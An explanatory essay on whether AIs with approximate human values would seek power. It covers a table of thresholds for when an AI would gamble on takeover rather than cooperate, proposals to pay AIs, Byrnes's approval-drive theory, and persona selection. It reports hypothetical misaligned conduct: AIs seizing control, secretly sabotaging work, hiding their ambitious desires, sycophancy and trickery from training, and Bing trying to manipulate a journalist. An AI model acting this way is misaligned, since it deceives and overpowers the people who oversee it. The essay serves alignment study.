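If an AI has no ambitious desire and is sure to get 99% of what it wants by cooperating, it gambles only when success is more than 99% likely. If an ambitious desire that cooperation does nothing to satisfy has 10% of the weight, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.9, and the threshold falls to 89.1%.

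| Weight of the ambitious desire | Threshold if developers meet 99% of cheap desires | Threshold if they meet half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 45% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 5% |

Generous payment nearly doubles the threshold in every row, but it matters most in practice for AIs with little ambition. An AI in the bottom row would take a one-in-eight chance of success no matter how well its developers paid it.

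Trust also affects the threshold. An AI without ambition that thinks there is only a 90% chance that its developers will keep paying has a threshold of 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%, the same as a trusting AI with a 10% weight on ambition. Developers who saved a little money by breaking a promise could therefore make an AI more dangerous without changing what it wanted.

The dispute about approximate values is partly about these weights. Grace's argument suggests that an AI trained to have human-like values might want little that it could get only by seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have at least one strong desire that cooperation could never satisfy. Nobody can yet measure these weights reliably, because an AI might reveal the desires that are easy to satisfy and hide its ambitious ones.

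The two sides also disagree about the chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be almost certain to win, and at 99.9% even the AI in the top row would gamble. Redwood accepts much of this in its proposal. Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied desires won't work indefinitely, because there would still be a high risk of AIs vastly more powerful than humanity taking control. The approach would mainly be useful for earlier AIs that mostly want to help and can't yet overpower anyone, but whose drive to score well makes their safety research sloppy.

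Even for those AIs, satisfying the easily met desires could backfire, because any ambitious desire would then have more influence over what the AI does next. The AI would be more reluctant to risk open rebellion, as the table shows, but it might sabotage its work whenever it was confident nobody would notice.

Payment could also make an AI lazy. Developers might train it to keep working hard, but that could teach it to want more than they had been giving it, much as a person's standards rise when good options are easy to find. Developers may also struggle to find out what it wants. When the proposal's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it up to $50 to spend on whatever it liked, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own.

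### Which human restraints an AI would share

People stop short of extremes because they get full, have other desires, run out of money or time, settle for good enough, control themselves, or haven't encountered a strong enough product. Some of these reasons depend on having a human body and a human life. An AI doesn't get full, but developers can choose to set a maximum on its score, which can have a similar effect.

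Competing desires restrain people partly because a person can be in only one place at a time. Someone who spends the evening watching videos can't also spend it with friends. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself could pursue many desires at once, and would have to choose between them only when it ran short of computing power. But more copies wouldn't help if the desires contradicted each other. An AI that wanted to win a contract and also wanted not to lie couldn't do both if winning required lying.

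Money, time and law restrain today's AIs more than they restrain people, since developers control how much computing an AI gets and what it is allowed to access. This restraint weakens as AIs become more capable. An AI can also search through options faster than a person, so it has less reason to settle for the first good one. An AI that is good at engineering could make its own superstimuli without waiting for a company to invent them.

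Self-control is the hardest to predict, because it requires an agent to want something and also want not to want it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks this ability comes mostly from a drive that future AIs may lack.

### The drive for approval

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, calls the drive *Approval Reward*. When someone you admire seems pleased with you, your brain rewards you. It also rewards you when you only imagine that person being pleased, so people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. By his account, the desires people endorse are mostly those that would impress their friends and heroes. A man who craves candy and wishes he didn't is comparing his craving with the kind of person he would be proud to be.

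The same drive helps people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures for months, but Byrnes thinks they also take pride in their discipline and enjoy that feeling the whole time.

Ordinary rewards don't produce this. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would learn to want to be seen following them, but wouldn't mind breaking them in private. If such an AI examined its own desires, it would find nothing to be ashamed of and would get better at pursuing them.

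Byrnes's theory explains some kinds of restraint better than others. Rats presumably don't seek approval from those they admire, yet they stop pressing a lever for food when they have had enough, and many prefer another rat's company to heroin. Fullness and competing desires can therefore limit an agent that has no interest in approval. The desire for approval explains more about why people keep their limits when they could remove them, for example why someone with a genie might refuse to force their religion on everyone else.

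The drive for approval can also push people towards extremes. Byrnes counts status-seeking among its effects, and people who want to outrank their rivals may never feel they have enough status. Developers who managed to build this drive into an AI would have to worry about whose approval it wanted.

### Whether models learn moderation from people

Today's chatbots do show some of this restraint, and Byrnes agrees that they probably picked it up by imitating human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop that idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant is something like a character in a story, it may have human scruples as well as a human way of talking.

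The imitation can include details that make no sense for an AI. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude once told employees that it would bring them their snacks itself, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would have wanted to train Claude to say that, so the claim more likely came from the human characters it had learned to imitate.

Approximate values have a better chance of being good enough than the comparison with evolution suggests. Pope argues that the safest way to copy something you don't fully understand is to copy the process that produced it. A person who repaints a picture by hand will get many details wrong, but will reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes, which a photograph would miss. Similarly, if developers forgot to list boredom among human values, a model that had learned how people behave might still have picked it up.

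Human writing contains vices too. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. By his account, its developers had trained it purely by imitation. He links later stages of training to other faults, with human ratings encouraging flattery, AI judges encouraging trickery, and automatic tests encouraging a ruthless pursuit of the literal goal. He expects each fault to grow as developers rely more on the method that encourages it.

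Byrnes therefore doubts that moderation learned by imitation will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants. An AI that imitates people will behave roughly as they do. An AI that searches will be ruthless unless something restrains it, and could act on "it's good if the human is happy" by forcibly drugging the human. He thinks an AI can get far beyond what people already know only by searching.

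To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without outside instruction. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to keep the ideas that worked, and that over the centuries this would dilute what they had learned from human text.

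A commenter replied that human inventors also judge their ideas by whether they work, and most of them aren't ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough would copy both the way they invent things and the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes thinks models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. The commenter guessed that developers probably could build such models, and would probably make them ruthless by accident.

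*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that even if today's assistants are human-like characters, their training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate. A model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from the assistant it had been, and the result might be something people would not want. Marks and colleagues recommend adding more examples of admirable AIs to the training data, which would at least give the model something better to extrapolate from.
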